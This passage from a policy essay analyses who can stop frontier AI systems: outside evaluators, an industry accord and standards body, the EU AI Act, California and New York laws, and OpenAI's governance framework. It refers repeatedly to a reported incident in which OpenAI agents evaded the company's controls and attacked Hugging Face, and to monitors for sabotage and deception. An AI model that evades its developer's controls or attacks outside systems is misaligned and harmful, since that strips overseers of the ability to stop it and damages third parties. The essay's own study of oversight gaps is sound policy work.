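thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo may find out whether a monitor could detect sabotage. Nobody from outside has the job of finding out whether the on-call staff pause a run when the monitor raises an alert, or what happens to them if they do. An evaluator could answer that from pager records and a few private interviews, at far less risk to trade secrets than a study of the training data.

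### Whether an evaluator should be able to halt a run

Neither company's announcement gives an evaluator the power to halt anything. The evaluators report to the company and, within limits, to the public. Business Standard reports METR's finding that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with development. It is valuable that an outsider can now publish such a finding, but only Anthropic decides whether to slow down in response.

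Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but a bank inspector works for an agency that can order the bank to stop a practice, and METR doesn't work for an agency with that power.

There are good reasons not to give evaluators a full veto. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by several large laboratories, and its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) argues that outside assessments complement internal governance but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better. The forum's members benefit from this conclusion, but the Hugging Face investigation gives it some support. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside investigators had six days on site and handed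 much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator who approved restarts would also share the blame for a bad one, and might then be slower to criticise it.

A narrower power would avoid most of these problems. The company could let an embedded evaluator raise alerts through the same system its own monitors use, with the same 30-minute limit and default to pause. The evaluator could then publish how often staff cleared its alerts.

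### The accord and the planned standards body

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to maintain internal safety controls, let an outside auditor examine them, and make a board committee responsible for them. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it has had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of keeping the agreement. An auditor under the accord can check whether a company has a working off switch for its AI agents, but can't use it.

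Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would set practical benchmarks for the safety promises the three companies have already made, and help developers test models before release. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies were still considering whether it should assess models itself.

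Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their planned standards authority on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they now intend to go ahead without it. Without it, the authority would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law obliges most brokers to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel them, and the SEC supervises it. A laboratory that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave. Meta rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

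### Shared limits and the cost of pausing alone

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its pretraining delay, OpenAI and Anthropic called for rules that would bind their competitors too. According to Business Standard, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would need additional safeguards before a system crossed each successive threshold. Amodei proposed legislation that would require audited risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He wants any federal law to let states go further and to allow lawsuits against companies that comply with it.

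The argument for common rules is that they make a pause cheaper. In an invented example, two rival laboratories each suspect a fault in their latest training run. A month's pause would cost each $20 million in idle hardware and staff time. A laboratory that paused alone would also lose $200 million in sales to the other. Continuing the run would carry a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the laboratory $1 billion, an expected loss of $100 million.

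Pausing alone: $20 million + $200 million = $220 million

Continuing, if both continue: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million

Pausing together: $20 million

Neither laboratory would pause alone, although both would be $80 million better off if both paused. But each would have reason to break a promise to pause together, because cheating would bring in $200 million in sales for an expected loss of $100 million. Such a promise works only if someone can detect cheating and make it cost more than it earns. The accord has no such penalty, and none appears in the reports on the planned standards body.

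For the same reason, rules in one country can achieve only a limited amount. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. That limit matters for pauses of several months, but hardly for a rule requiring a laboratory to stop an agent that has escaped its sandbox.

OpenAI's proposed thresholds are also far from usable as triggers. Business Standard points out that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI system exceeds humans, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor. A rule about observable events, such as an unauthorised connection to the internet, would be much easier to enforce.

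### Companies that write their own rules

Critics suspect the companies want regulation they can control. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it.

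This is only partly fair as a test of sincerity, because a company can honestly want everyone to pause and still refuse to pause alone, as the example of the two laboratories shows. OpenAI and Anthropic have since passed part of the test anyway, by halting or postponing some work at their own expense.

The suspicion is more convincing when applied to the design of particular rules. A standards body that measures companies against their own promises rewards those that promise little. OpenAI approves many members of the teams that assess it and helps set the scope of the assessments. thezvi worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to write risk reports without changing anything, and notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own policy.

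The companies' best reply is that they know the technology and the government often doesn't. ETV Bharat reports concerns within the industry that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacks the expertise and money to examine the most advanced models properly. That is a reason to have the companies help write technical standards, but not to let them decide whether they have met those standards or when a paused system may restart.

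Amodei himself called for a stronger arrangement in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He proposed a government agency that could block or pull models posing an unacceptable risk, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In the United States, this would come closer to outside stop authority than anything the companies have signed. But an agency that could only pull released models would have had no power over the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

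### Stopping a system under European law

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for stopping "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them while they are in use and interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state". Cutting off the model's output wouldn't meet this standard if it left a task dangerously half done.

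Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers companies that use high-risk systems. A bank whose agent assesses loan applications must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the bank has reason to believe the system may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use without waiting for the supplier to agree, and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

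Together these two articles come closer to establishing stop authority than any other law discussed here, because they require both the means to stop and people with authority. Still, the duty to suspend falls on the bank as a whole. The Act doesn't specify whether the person overseeing the agent may stop it when the head of lending objects, so the bank must decide that in its own rules.

Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life after sale, and to use that data to check that the system still complies. This addresses the problem of evidence going out of date, though the supplier does the checking.

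These rules do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will take effect on the same dates. Many agents will never be covered. A coding assistant or a shop's refund agent, for example, would usually fall outside the high-risk list, however much damage it could do.

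The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, already apply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those who sign the code's safety chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they don't, they must act before going ahead, which may mean restricting or recalling the model. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

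Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power extends to running systems, but it is slow and mostly limited to models on the market. The Commission would need evidence and would have to follow a procedure, so it could not stop an agent that does its damage within an hour. A withdrawal would cut off European customers but leave the model running in the laboratory. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The code calls for its signatories to manage risk during development too, but a laboratory's unreleased model is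 still largely beyond the Commission's power to recall.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses more on models used inside the laboratory. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around its oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

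California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face on 20 July, so if these deadlines had applied, the reports would have been due by 4 August in California and 23 July in New York. The agents had lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July. Incident reports come too late to stop the incident, but they can help other laboratories avoid the same failure.

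The attack might not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Fines under SB 53 can reach $1 million per violation, a twentieth of the cost of the month-long pause in the earlier example. A lawsuit may worry a company more. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to change its conduct, but usually only after months of argument.

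Other bills deal with auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. Losing a certificate would give a developer a reason to stop, but a weaker one than an order would. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. In Illinois, Anthropic backed SB 315, which The Decoder describes as a transparency bill like SB 53 and RAISE.

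SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids retaliation against them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports. RAISE has no equivalent protection of its own.

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to certain recipients, but embedded evaluators aren't on the list. An OpenAI employee who tells Apollo about an ignored alert may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general. This could make staff reluctant to talk, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. The law also doesn't expressly protect an engineer who halts a training run because of a danger. A state could close both gaps by adding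 evaluators to the list and giving staff a right to pause work in good faith, as Norway does for safety representatives.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. It argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability. The state laws provide some accountability, mostly for what companies disclose.

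### How OpenAI applies these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 turns such duties into procedures. It covers a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This threshold follows California's definition of catastrophic risk and is much lower than the threshold of thousands of deaths in the company's *Preparedness Framework*.

OpenAI keeps an incident response plan. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff assess how serious the incident is, contain it if necessary, look for the cause, and work out whether the law requires a report. The plan sensibly puts containment before reporting. But although the framework commits OpenAI to meeting legal deadlines for reports, it sets no deadline for stopping the model.

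Its coverage of internal use is also limited. The procedures apply to models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI doesn't define those cases. The framework's description of loss of control includes models that evade their developer's controls and autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. California's law also lists cyberattacks among those acts, but OpenAI's framework doesn't. Agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control anyway, because they evaded OpenAI's controls.

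The part of the framework most useful for stopping a system is a record of why OpenAI considers each model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that judgement might no longer hold. These conditions could trigger a pause. For models under EU law, the framework instead requires OpenAI to reassess a risk and update its report as appropriate if the basis for accepting that risk has been seriously undermined. The model may keep running in the meantime, whereas under OpenAI's September guidelines a training run would pause.
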